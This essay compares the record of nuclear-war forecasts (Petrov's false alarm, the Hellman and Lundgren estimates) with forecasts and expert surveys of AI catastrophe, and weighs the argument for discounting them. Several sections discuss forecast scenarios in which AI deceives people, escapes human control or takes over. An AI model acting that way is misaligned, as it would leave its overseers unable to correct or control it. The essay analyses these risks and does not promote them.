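On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and told his superiors so. He was right, as sunlight had triggered the satellites' sensors. He later explained that he had "a funny feeling in my gut", that the system was new, and that an American attack with only five missiles made no sense.

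In the popular version of the story, Petrov prevented a nuclear war. That version assumes that Soviet leaders would have launched their missiles as soon as they believed the warning. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes a much slower procedure:

1. The command centres above Petrov's would probably have assessed the alarm and passed it to the General Staff.
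2. The General Staff would have set up a conference call, probably including the Soviet leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
3. If they agreed, they would have issued a preliminary command. This was not an order to launch, but it switched on the channels that could carry one.
4. They would then have waited for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before deciding whether to launch.

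Soviet planners considered launching on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it, partly because their radars could not detect incoming missiles early enough. If their procedure in 1983 had required nuclear explosions before a launch, a false alarm alone would not have caused them to launch.

Podvig's account greatly weakens the claim that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war, but it doesn't show that the risk was zero. Podvig notes that the Soviet system technically allowed a launch on warning alone, and that hardly any documents about Soviet accidents are available. A preliminary command issued during a tense autumn would also have left the Soviet Union needing only one more order to launch. Petrov still deserves credit, because he couldn't have known what his superiors would do.

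The United States had false alarms too. In 1979 its warning computers showed 2,200 incoming Soviet missiles because simulation software had somehow fed into the live system. According to the Arms Control Association, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, said he was a minute away from phoning Carter to recommend retaliation when he learned the alarm was false. Carter would still have had to decide whether to take his advice.

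### Hellman's estimate

Hellman published his first estimate in 2008 and later explained it to students in Stanford University's *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*. He kept the problem manageable by considering only crises over Cuba, and multiplied four numbers to get the estimate.

He counted three events in 50 years that could have started such a crisis: the placing of American missiles in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and American plans for missile defences in eastern Europe. That gave a rate of 6% a year. One of the three led to a crisis, so he multiplied by a third to get 2% a year. He put the chance that a crisis would lead to nuclear use at 10% to 50%, which gave 0.2% to 1% a year for nuclear use. He used the same range for the chance that nuclear use would grow into a full-scale war, which gave 0.02%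 to 0.5% a year for such a war.

The first two steps contribute less than they seem to, because the number of events cancels out. Three events in 50 years, multiplied by one crisis in three events, is one crisis in 50 years, and counting ten events would have given the same answer. He has since combined the two steps into one.

The weakest step is the third, from crisis to nuclear use, which Hellman admits is subjective. He discounted Bundy's estimate of 1% because Bundy had not known about the torpedoes or the short-range weapons in Cuba. That is a fair reason to raise the estimate, but it doesn't show by how much. Using 1% would reduce the low end for nuclear use from 0.2% a year to 0.02%.

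By 2021 Hellman preferred a simpler argument, which led him to estimate the risk of a major nuclear war at about 1% a year. He thinks 10% must be too high, because the world has survived so long. Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, allows that even this upper limit might need to be reconsidered if the world has simply been lucky, though that would have taken extraordinary luck. He also thinks 0.1% is too low, because present policies could then continue for about 1,000 years before a war became likely. If a crisis like that of 1962 happened every 66 years, the world would go through 15 in that time, and he finds it hard to believe that none would lead to nuclear war.

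That lower limit depends on the same unknown number. If each crisis carried a one-in-three risk, the chance that at least one of 15 would end in nuclear war is 99.8%. If each carried Bundy's 1%, it is 14%. So the argument works if Kennedy's estimate was roughly right, but not if Bundy's was. Hellman's estimate of 1% a year is plausible, but the evidence does not rule out a risk ten times lower.

### Lundgren's estimate

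In *What Are the Odds?* (2013), Lundgren estimated the total risk of nuclear war over the whole Cold War at 61%, or about 2.1% a year. He considered three ways a war could start and used Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, to account for the fact that no nuclear war had occurred.

To estimate the chance of a deliberate war arising from a crisis, he averaged Kennedy's and Bundy's estimates for the Cuban crisis, which gave 21%, then lowered the figure because no war followed. He assumed that all the other Cold War crises together were as dangerous as the Cuban one, and arrived at a 14% chance for the whole period.

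For accidents and false alarms, he started with a published list of 20 mishaps and assumed the Soviet side had about as many. He assumed a false missile warning was five times as likely to mislead a government as a mishap during a crisis, because leaders had so little time to check a warning. He also assigned each kind of mishap a chance of leading to war if nobody corrected the mistake. This gave a risk of 35%.

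The crises and mishaps that actually occurred therefore carried a combined 44% risk of nuclear war. Lundgren reached 61% by adding the risk from crises and mishaps that could have happened but didn't, and from a large conventional war that turned nuclear. He estimated the risk from conventional war using how often the great powers had fought each other before 1945, and assumed that 65% of such wars would now become nuclear.

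Lundgren's weakest step is his treatment of Petrov's false alarm. He counts it as the only mishap in 66 years that anyone mistook for an attack, even though Petrov reported it as false. Leaving it out lowers the risk from mishaps from 35% to 15%, and the combined risk from actual crises and mishaps from 44% to about 27%. He also puts the chance of nuclear war at 40% if Petrov had not reported the alarm as false, which is hard to reconcile with Podvig's description of Soviet procedure.

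Many of his other inputs are guesses too. When Lundgren set ten of them to half or double their original values, the total ranged from 16% to 95%. He is right that this range doesn't entitle people to believe whatever they like, but that doesn't make his central figure reliable. His calculation shows that a risk above 50% is consistent with the absence of war, and that someone with different but reasonable assumptions could get a much lower figure.

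### Caution or luck?

Baum and colleagues compiled a list of 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war, perhaps the largest of its kind. They declined to calculate a probability from it because experts disagree about how close the incidents came to war. Researchers at Chatham House, a London think tank, argued in 2014 that the world had been lucky, and that individuals had several times prevented disaster, often by disobeying protocol. The French strategist Bruno Tertrais argued in 2017 that no incident since the Second World War had come close to nuclear war. Gavin writes that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban crisis.

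There is good evidence that leaders were reluctant to go to war. In 1962 the Soviet leadership considered letting its commander in Cuba use short-range nuclear weapons against an invasion, but ordered him not to. Kennedy refused to retaliate when a U.S. spy plane was shot down over Cuba. He and Khrushchev both had strong reasons to avoid a war that could have destroyed their countries.

But leaders did not control everything their forces did. On the day Soviet officers shot down the plane over Cuba, another American spy plane got lost and flew into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters tried to intercept it, and the American fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear missiles. Neither the president nor the premier had planned any of this, so even if both were far from choosing nuclear war, their forces may have been closer to starting one.

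Luck is also a less convincing explanation the more often it has to occur. If the person in charge in each of five separate incidents had been as likely to escalate as to hold back, the chance of all five holding back would have been only 3%. A run of cautious decisions therefore suggests that people in such positions are usually cautious, but it doesn't show how cautious they are. If each had a 90% chance of holding back, all five would probably do so, yet a 10% risk of escalation per incident would be alarming.

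For the same reason, a longer list of near misses doesn't always mean a higher risk. Each incident might have started a war, but the safeguards worked. Lundgren counted Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that some Soviet leaders may have feared was cover for an attack, as three false warnings. Leaving it out lowers his estimate of the risk from mishaps only from 35% to 33%. The political scientist Andrew Bennett notes that the list is incomplete because governments still keep some records secret. He thinks a fuller list could help set a minimum for the risk, but that would also require better evidence of how close each incident came to war.

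In *The unbearable lightness of luck*, Pelopidas warns that overconfidence in the ability to control nuclear weapons is dangerous. A leader who believes that past crises were always under control may push the next one further than Kennedy or Khrushchev did.

### Wars that would leave no witnesses

Another reason for caution is observer selection, the bias that arises because people can observe only outcomes that leave someone alive. Anyone who asks how likely a nuclear war that killed everyone was will find that none took place, whether the risk was 0.1% a year or 10%. Human survival is therefore poor evidence that such a war was unlikely, though philosophers disagree about whether it is any evidence at all.

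This does little to excuse most of the failed forecasts, because the events they predicted would have left plenty of witnesses. If bombs had gone off by 1970, as Snow said they would, billions of people would have known. The same is true of the deadly explosions every four or five years that a scientist predicted in 1974, and of the nuclear attack that Lugar's experts thought possible by 2015. Even a war between the superpowers would probably have left many survivors. In one of his grimmer calculations, Lundgren assumes that such a war and the famine after it would have killed 80% of the world's population, which by his figures would have left nearly 800 million people alive.

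Suppose the chance of nuclear use was 10% a year and one use in ten would have killed everyone. Without allowing for observer selection, the chance of 81 years with no use is about 1 in 5,000. Among the histories in which people survived to look back, it is about 1 in 2,300. So even after allowing for observer selection, a 10% yearly chance is very hard to believe.

Observer selection matters more for forecasts of extinction, such as the first of the three outcomes Russell described in 1950. Even for those forecasts, it only weakens the evidence that the risk was low and gives no reason to think it was high. Russell's forecast as a whole was still wrong, because none of the three outcomes had happened by 2001.

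## What AI forecasters predict and how their forecasts have fared

Many forecasts of AI catastrophe, like many of the nuclear ones, lack a deadline, a probability or a clear condition. AI catastrophe here means that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control. Forecasters define it more narrowly or more loosely, which explains some of the gap between their numbers.

Many people first heard of these forecasts in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Other researchers then gave their own odds.

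### Near-certainty, on a condition

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that everyone on Earth will die if anyone uses anything like present methods to build a superintelligence, an AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task. The newsletter Understanding AI places Soares at one end of a spectrum and people who think AI is practically useless at the other.

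Yudkowsky and Soares put the probability close to 100% that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods. That outcome would be unmistakable, but the forecast has no deadline, so it can't fail until someone builds a superintelligence. The CIA director's forecast about a Chinese bomb was also conditional and had no deadline, and it began to look poor only after China got one. Nobody would be left to score Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast if it came true, but they will have been wrong if a company builds a superintelligence with present methods and people are still alive decades later.

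Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that September, has made a milder forecast of this kind. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.) If people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he wrote, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and then "most people could die". His condition is looser than theirs because, whatever happened, people could argue afterwards about whether the alignment had been robust enough, much as they can argue about whether Kahn's arms control ever took place.

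### Dated warnings and personal odds

In September, Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. In November, he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia.

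That forecast expires in November 2029, but it describes the chance only as "high". Even a 30% chance over three years would imply an annual hazard of about 11%, though this is less than half of what Snow's deadline implied. The explainer *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives Christiano's earlier figures as a 22% chance of an AI takeover, with no deadline, and a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

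Other researchers and executives have given numbers, mostly without dates. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, quotes one from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports another from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who called his figure "ridiculously high". The table also includes three that Axios collected.

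| Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Everyone dies, if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods | None | Near certain |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | November 2029 | "High" |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, September 2026 | Human extinction | September 2036 | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | AI causes human extinction | None | 10% to 20% |
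| Nanda | AI leads to human extinction | None | At least 10% |
| Bengio, 2023 | It "turns out catastrophic" | None | 20% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None | 25% |

Only Hubinger's forecast has a clear event, a deadline and a number. Spread evenly over the decade, 10% is about 1% a year, the same as Hellman's estimate for a major nuclear war. If humanity survives until 2036, that will hardly count against a 10% forecast, so the outcome won't prove that critics were right to call it alarmist. Axios points out that in a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Someone who uses the number that way is seriously worried but hasn't calculated the probability.

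### What surveys of experts find

Quoted individuals may be no more typical of AI researchers than Snow was of nuclear strategists, so surveys matter here too. The research group AI Impacts polled AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. For the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues.

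For one question, respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can outperform humans at every task, would exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The prediction market Manifold reproduces the question in *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*. The median for "extremely bad" was 5%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%, according to the same treaty proposal.

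Nobody can score that answer, because it is conditional, has no deadline, and uses "e.g.", which leaves open what else would count. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes critics who object instead that speculation about the future distracts people from the harm AI already does through discrimination and loss of privacy. That objection is about priorities, so the 5% estimate could be right even if the critics are too.

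The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked for forecasts with specific dates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, had 169 experts and superforecasters exchange arguments and revise their forecasts over several months. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave AI a 12% chance of causing one by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 2%. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.4%. Participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

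In a follow-up, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The medians were 32% and 1% for the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within five years. The sceptics' figure was about eight times higher for this milder event, so some of their doubt was about whether anything could wipe out humanity.

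The institute has run a standing panel since June 2025, and it had 339 experts by that November (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In May and June 2026, the institute asked members to forecast the event used in the tournament, the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, under two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid-progress scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The bottom two rows of the table below give the median forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

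| Who | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | | | 2% |
| Experts, 2022 | | | 12% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Hubinger's forecast is far outside this range. He gives extinction within ten years at least twice the probability that the median expert, even assuming rapid progress, gives to a much smaller disaster by 2050. The new panel includes economists and policy specialists as well as computer scientists, so the two expert groups are not comparable, and the difference between them doesn't show that experts have become calmer since 2022.

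The panel's experts gave a median 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The superforecasters' median was 70%. Both groups thought that if such a disaster happens at all, there is a one-in-four chance it will come by 2031. For the experts, that implies roughly a 15% chance of one by 2031.

A second recent survey gives much higher numbers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi survey of 272 experts in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of the 24 kinds of AI risk they considered at least a 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if governments and companies take no new precautions. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With practical precautions, five risks were still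 above 10%.

Their definition of a catastrophe was much broader. It covered any event that caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or harm on a civilisational scale, such as a global collapse of democracy. The other panel's event also included $100 billion in damage, and its threshold for deaths was only 50, yet its experts thought it less likely. The broad category of civilisational harm may explain some of the difference. Saeri and colleagues also report means, which were higher than medians in Lugar's survey.

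### Most forecasters expected too little progress

None of these catastrophe forecasts has reached its deadline, but many forecasts of AI's abilities have. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it less, and only company leaders somewhat overestimated it.

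| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
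| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

The last forecast, from AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, was off by about 28 years. Todd himself had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86. When former Google chief Eric Schmidt predicted this kind of progress in 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

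Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI began improving faster in 2024, and he gave too much weight to the chance that it would return to the older, slower trend. He also misread low test scores. On the curve such scores usually follow, a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so the score of a model that still fails nearly every question may soon start to rise quickly.

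Todd's guess of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026, however, may prove too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence during 2027, predicted faster progress than has occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both worked on the scenario, put real progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and revised this to about 75% in July. At the lower pace, the leap to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029.

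Todd chose which forecasts to score, and most of the misses have one cause, the faster trend since 2024, so they are closer to one large surprise than to half a dozen independent ones. But the Forecasting Research Institute found the same pattern in a tournament whose questions it had set in 2022. By 2025 it had outcomes for 38 of the 172 questions. The figures below, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, are the probabilities that participants had given to the AI results that occurred.

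| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The same people overestimated green technology, so they did not underestimate new technology in general. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.6 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

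### Were the worried forecasters more accurate?

As a group, the tournament's superforecasters gave lower odds of AI catastrophe than the experts and were more surprised by AI progress. That surprise is only a weak reason to trust the people who worry more, because the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. Among individuals, the institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy and estimates of long-term risk, for AI and for other dangers.

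The result is weak evidence in either direction. Few of the 38 questions were about AI, and individual participants did no better overall than a rule that predicted no change. The ability to predict test scores three years ahead may also have little to do with the ability to judge whether a superintelligence would kill people.

Still, the surprises should lead some sceptics to raise their forecasts. The 2026 panel's median risk for 2050 and 2100 is about five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. A forecaster who gave a low figure in 2022 because capable AI seemed generations away no longer has that reason and should now give a higher figure. An AI winning a mathematics medal gives much less reason to revise a forecast that was low because the forecaster thought capable AI would be easy to control.

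### Have AI warnings already proved false?

Critics say that AI forecasters have raised false alarms. In September 2026, Bolt (2026) argued against AI "doomerism" on the conservative site Townhall by citing Hinton's failed forecast about jobs, in an article titled *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*. Hinton had said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. He has since admitted he was wrong.

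AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent predictions of this kind. By August 2026 it had settled five of twelve predictions, and only one of those five had come true. The first five rows below use its short wording. The last two rows are public statements that critics might mistake for forecasts.

| Source | Claim | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
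| Hinton | "Radiologists obsolete" | 2021 | Failed |
| Amodei | "AI writes 90% of code" | 2025 | Failed |
| Elon Musk | "AI smarter than any human by end of 2025" | End of 2025 | Failed |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI | "AI agents join the workforce in 2025" | End of 2025 | Failed, by the Ledger's reading |
| Forecaster not named | "IMO gold medal" | 2025 | Came true |
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" | None | Never a forecast |
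| Employees of AI companies, July 2026 | "A real risk" that AI progress outruns human control | None | Never a forecast |

The Ledger's verdict on Altman is debatable, because he wrote in January 2025 only that "we may see the first AI agents" join the workforce. The other three failures are real. But all four forecasts were about what AI would be able to do or whose work it would take over, not about catastrophe. They do show that famous people in AI, including Hinton, can be confidently wrong about dates, which is a fair reason to discount Christiano's three years somewhat. Todd's finding suggests discounting the company leaders' timelines modestly, since what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

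The Ledger also records what it calls "the loudest public predictions", so it has the same flaw as Mueller's list of nuclear prophecies. Loud predictions about AI tend to be bold, and the Ledger's settled cases don't include the cautious forecasts that events overtook, such as the forecast of 2054 for a famous mathematics problem.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* (2023) compares the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war but gives no date or probability. Nor does *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the American government to help develop ways of slowing AI development if necessary. Both are warnings that support a policy. The same is true of the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and of OpenAI's 2019 decision to delay releasing GPT-2 for fear of misuse.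 One can think these precautions excessive, but none involved a prediction of disaster that proved false.

It is hard to find a prominent researcher who predicted an AI catastrophe by a date that has already passed, partly because so few gave dates. Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than humans might be 5 to 20 years away, a range that ends in 2043. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes Coxon as writing in September 2026 that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". That claim has a deadline, but the word "could" means it will still be defensible in 2030 even if no catastrophe has happened.

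The forecasts from the experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed will be easier to refute. If each of the 18 risks had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, and the risks were independent, the chance of no catastrophe would be 15%. The risks overlap, so the chance implied by the experts' forecasts must be higher, perhaps much higher. But if 2030 ends with no AI disaster on that scale, critics will have a forecast with a date and probabilities to hold against the experts.

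## The argument for discounting AI forecasts, premise by premise

Several writers conclude from failed prophecies, the nuclear ones among them, that people should give less weight to forecasts of AI catastrophe. In its nuclear form the argument has four steps:

1. Experts confidently forecast nuclear catastrophe.
2. They were wrong, because forecasts of catastrophe tend to be too high.
3. Forecasts of AI catastrophe are of the same kind.
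4. So people should mark them down.

The first premise is true of Snow, Morgenthau and some others, but not of most of the experts polled about nuclear war. The second is true of forecasts of the number of nuclear states. It is less certain for nuclear war, because the world may have been lucky or the warnings may have helped. The argument can still hold despite both problems if its defenders claim only that alarmed experts are often wrong. The harder questions are whether AI forecasts are of the same kind and how much to discount them.

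### Who makes the argument

Mueller (2026), the political scientist who collected many of the failed nuclear forecasts, makes the most direct version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*. He places Morgenthau and Schell in a long line of alarmists that now ends with people who give AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade. In between came fears about the rise of Japan and China and about international terrorism. As those threats subsided, he writes, the alarmists were left with AI. He also agrees with a New York Times editorial that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. This point supports his opponents' case, since societies rarely decide to restrain something that nobody has warned them about.

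The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker argued more broadly, in a 2018 newspaper essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, that experts who put a number on a very unlikely disaster are reporting how confident they feel. He thinks such numbers run high because people overrate dangers that are easy to imagine, dwell on the negative, and take prophets of doom for serious thinkers. He compared the fear of annihilation by AI to the Y2K bug, a fault in how old programs stored dates that many people expected to cause chaos on 1 January 2000. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs, and almost nothing went wrong, even in countries that had hardly prepared. Y2K is an unusually clear false alarm because those countries show what happened without the precautions, a comparison nobody can make for nuclear war.

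However, Pinker put nuclear war in a different category from Y2K. He listed nuclear war and climate change among the threats that are real and "nowhere near being solved". So one of the best-known critics of doom forecasts still thinks the nuclear danger is real, even though those forecasts failed.

In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies society and industry, gives the fullest account of why such forecasts keep appearing. He thinks the demand for technological apocalypses is much greater than the supply, and that each forecast of one develops in much the same way. Thinkers first show, usually soundly, that something would destroy civilisation if taken to an extreme. Some of them then describe how this could happen within a decade or two, using looser assumptions but calling the result a scenario. Activists, journalists and novelists drop the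 caveats. After 20 or 30 years the public loses interest, and nobody announces that the forecast was wrong.

Landau-Taylor thinks the error is always to conclude that something will happen soon because it is possible in principle. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard popularised the idea of cobalt bombs, which would spread long-lasting radioactive fallout. The fallout could kill everyone outside a shelter if it covered the whole Earth evenly, but the weather would make that practically impossible, and nobody ever built such a bomb. For AI, Landau-Taylor's example is a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. It assumed a particular path of development because that path was simpler to analyse, though she admitted it was relatively unrealistic.

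Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, argues that computer models give prophecies an "illusory objectivity". He cites *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book that used a computer simulation to support fears of overpopulation and collapse, as a precedent. Shermer (2026), in *AI Apocalypse Redux*, thinks people evolved to assume that any rustle in the grass is a predator, because a false alarm did our ancestors little harm while a missed predator could kill them.

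Together these writers make a better argument than the four steps alone, because they explain why the forecasts were too high. Alarming stories attract an audience, forecasters face little penalty for being wrong, and experts can often tell that something is possible without knowing when it will happen. These factors aren't specific to nuclear weapons, so if they misled the nuclear forecasters, they could mislead AI forecasters too.

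### Is the record of doom really so bad?

A list of failed warnings means little unless someone has also looked for warnings that came true. People who warned about tobacco and leaded petrol were right, but they seldom appear on lists of prophets of doom. In *the doomers were right*, the blogger algon33 disputes the usual view, which the essay describes as a path "lined with skulls of would be doomsayers". One of its targets is the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who compared fears about AI to old fears about coffee.

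Calling a forecast "failed" can be misleading, as one of the critics' own examples shows. Mueller and Landau-Taylor both cite the fear, between the world wars, that the next war would destroy civilisation. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and that air power would do more than anything else to cause this. War came seven years later. Bombers burned London, Dresden and Tokyo, and the war killed about 7% of Europe's population. Landau-Taylor is right that civilisation survived, and that the Thirty Years' War had killed about as large a share of Europeans three centuries earlier. But anyone who had dismissed Baldwin's warning and so expected no great war would have been much more wrong than he was.

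Overconfident forecasters can also be worth listening to. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted a sample of past futurists whom nobody had chosen for their accuracy, so he asked researchers to score the non-fiction predictions of three science fiction writers. He reports in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that, of the scorable predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, Isaac Asimov got 44% right, Arthur C. Clarke 47% and Robert Heinlein 32%. He also cites a 2002 assessment that judged about 45% of the forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's book *The Year 2000* to be accurate. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser thought Kahn and Wiener had written as if they were 90% to 95% sure.

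If Muehlhauser is right, the two men were badly overconfident. Saying 95% every time and being right 45% of the time gives an average Brier score of about 0.50, whereas saying 45% would have given about 0.25. Correcting for this means lowering their stated confidence, but a 45% chance of something surprising can still matter a great deal. Karnofsky admits that nobody has a good benchmark for how hard these predictions were. Most of the predictions were also about technology rather than catastrophe, so they don't show whether people who forecast catastrophe tend to overestimate its likelihood.

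The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander 2026) that sceptics have track records too. Pinker doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that language models would keep getting much more intelligent, and said in 2023, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". An OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the flow of fluids. If past misses are a reason to discount alarm, they are also a reason to discount Pinker's reassurance. But this reply has the same limit as the argument it answers, because Pinker was wrong about what AI would be able to do but could still be right about whether it will kill anyone.

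### Russell and Yudkowsky

Members of an online forum looked for a persuasive argument for catastrophe that had turned out false, and settled on Russell's forecast of extinction, barbarism or world government. One objected that observer selection biased the example, but another replied that two of Russell's three outcomes would have left survivors. If Russell had been right, anyone still reading him in a civilised country would be living under a world government, and nobody is. The reply is correct, so Russell's argument is a fair test case.

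The participant who raised the objection wanted to know how much to believe Yudkowsky. We can't work that out from one failed argument, but Russell's shows how a persuasive argument of this kind can fail. He listed the ways the situation of 1950 could end, and his list left out what happened. Yudkowsky and Soares can be nearly certain only if they have overlooked no route by which people survive.

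The comparison is weaker in another respect. UnHerd suggests that Russell failed partly because of "the enduring power of conservatism". In 1950, carrying on as before meant not using the bomb, but for AI companies it means building more capable systems every few months, so inertia offers much less protection.

Yudkowsky's own record is better evidence about him than Russell's is. In 2022 the researcher Ben Garfinkel collected some of Yudkowsky's early forecasts in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. By 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected that machines able to build things atom by atom would arrive by 2010 and would, by default, lead to human extinction. In 2001 he thought his small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate he imagined a few programmers in a basement making the decisive breakthrough with very little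 computing power, but AI has advanced by using enormous amounts of it.

Garfinkel admitted that he had picked examples unfavorable to Yudkowsky and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky's record look better. He concluded that people should not defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is clever and has thought about the subject for a long time. He still recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments, and noted that many other experts are very worried about AI. This discount is better supported than one based on nuclear forecasts, because the same person made the same kind of claim with similar confidence both times. But it applies to far fewer people, since Yudkowsky's mistakes about nanotechnology are no reason to doubt Hinton or Bengio.

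### How far AI resembles the bomb

Snow and Kahn were writing about weapons that had already destroyed two cities. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, so a forecast that one will kill everybody combines a prediction about technology with a prediction about behaviour, and either could fail. That is a reason to discount AI forecasts more, at least those with near dates. But we also have less evidence to reassure us. By 1960 the world had lived with the bomb for 15 years, which already counted against Snow's deadline, while we have no experience of living with a superintelligence. Most forecasters have also underestimated AI's progress since 2024, so the claim that superintelligence is coming soon deserves less of a discount than it once did.

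A second difference is that most nuclear wars would begin with a decision, while developers could lose control of an AI by mistake. The people who could have started a nuclear war had strong reasons not to, and their caution is a leading explanation for why the forecasts of war failed. If caution kept the nuclear peace, that peace is weak evidence that AI will be safe, which is a reason to discount AI forecasts less.

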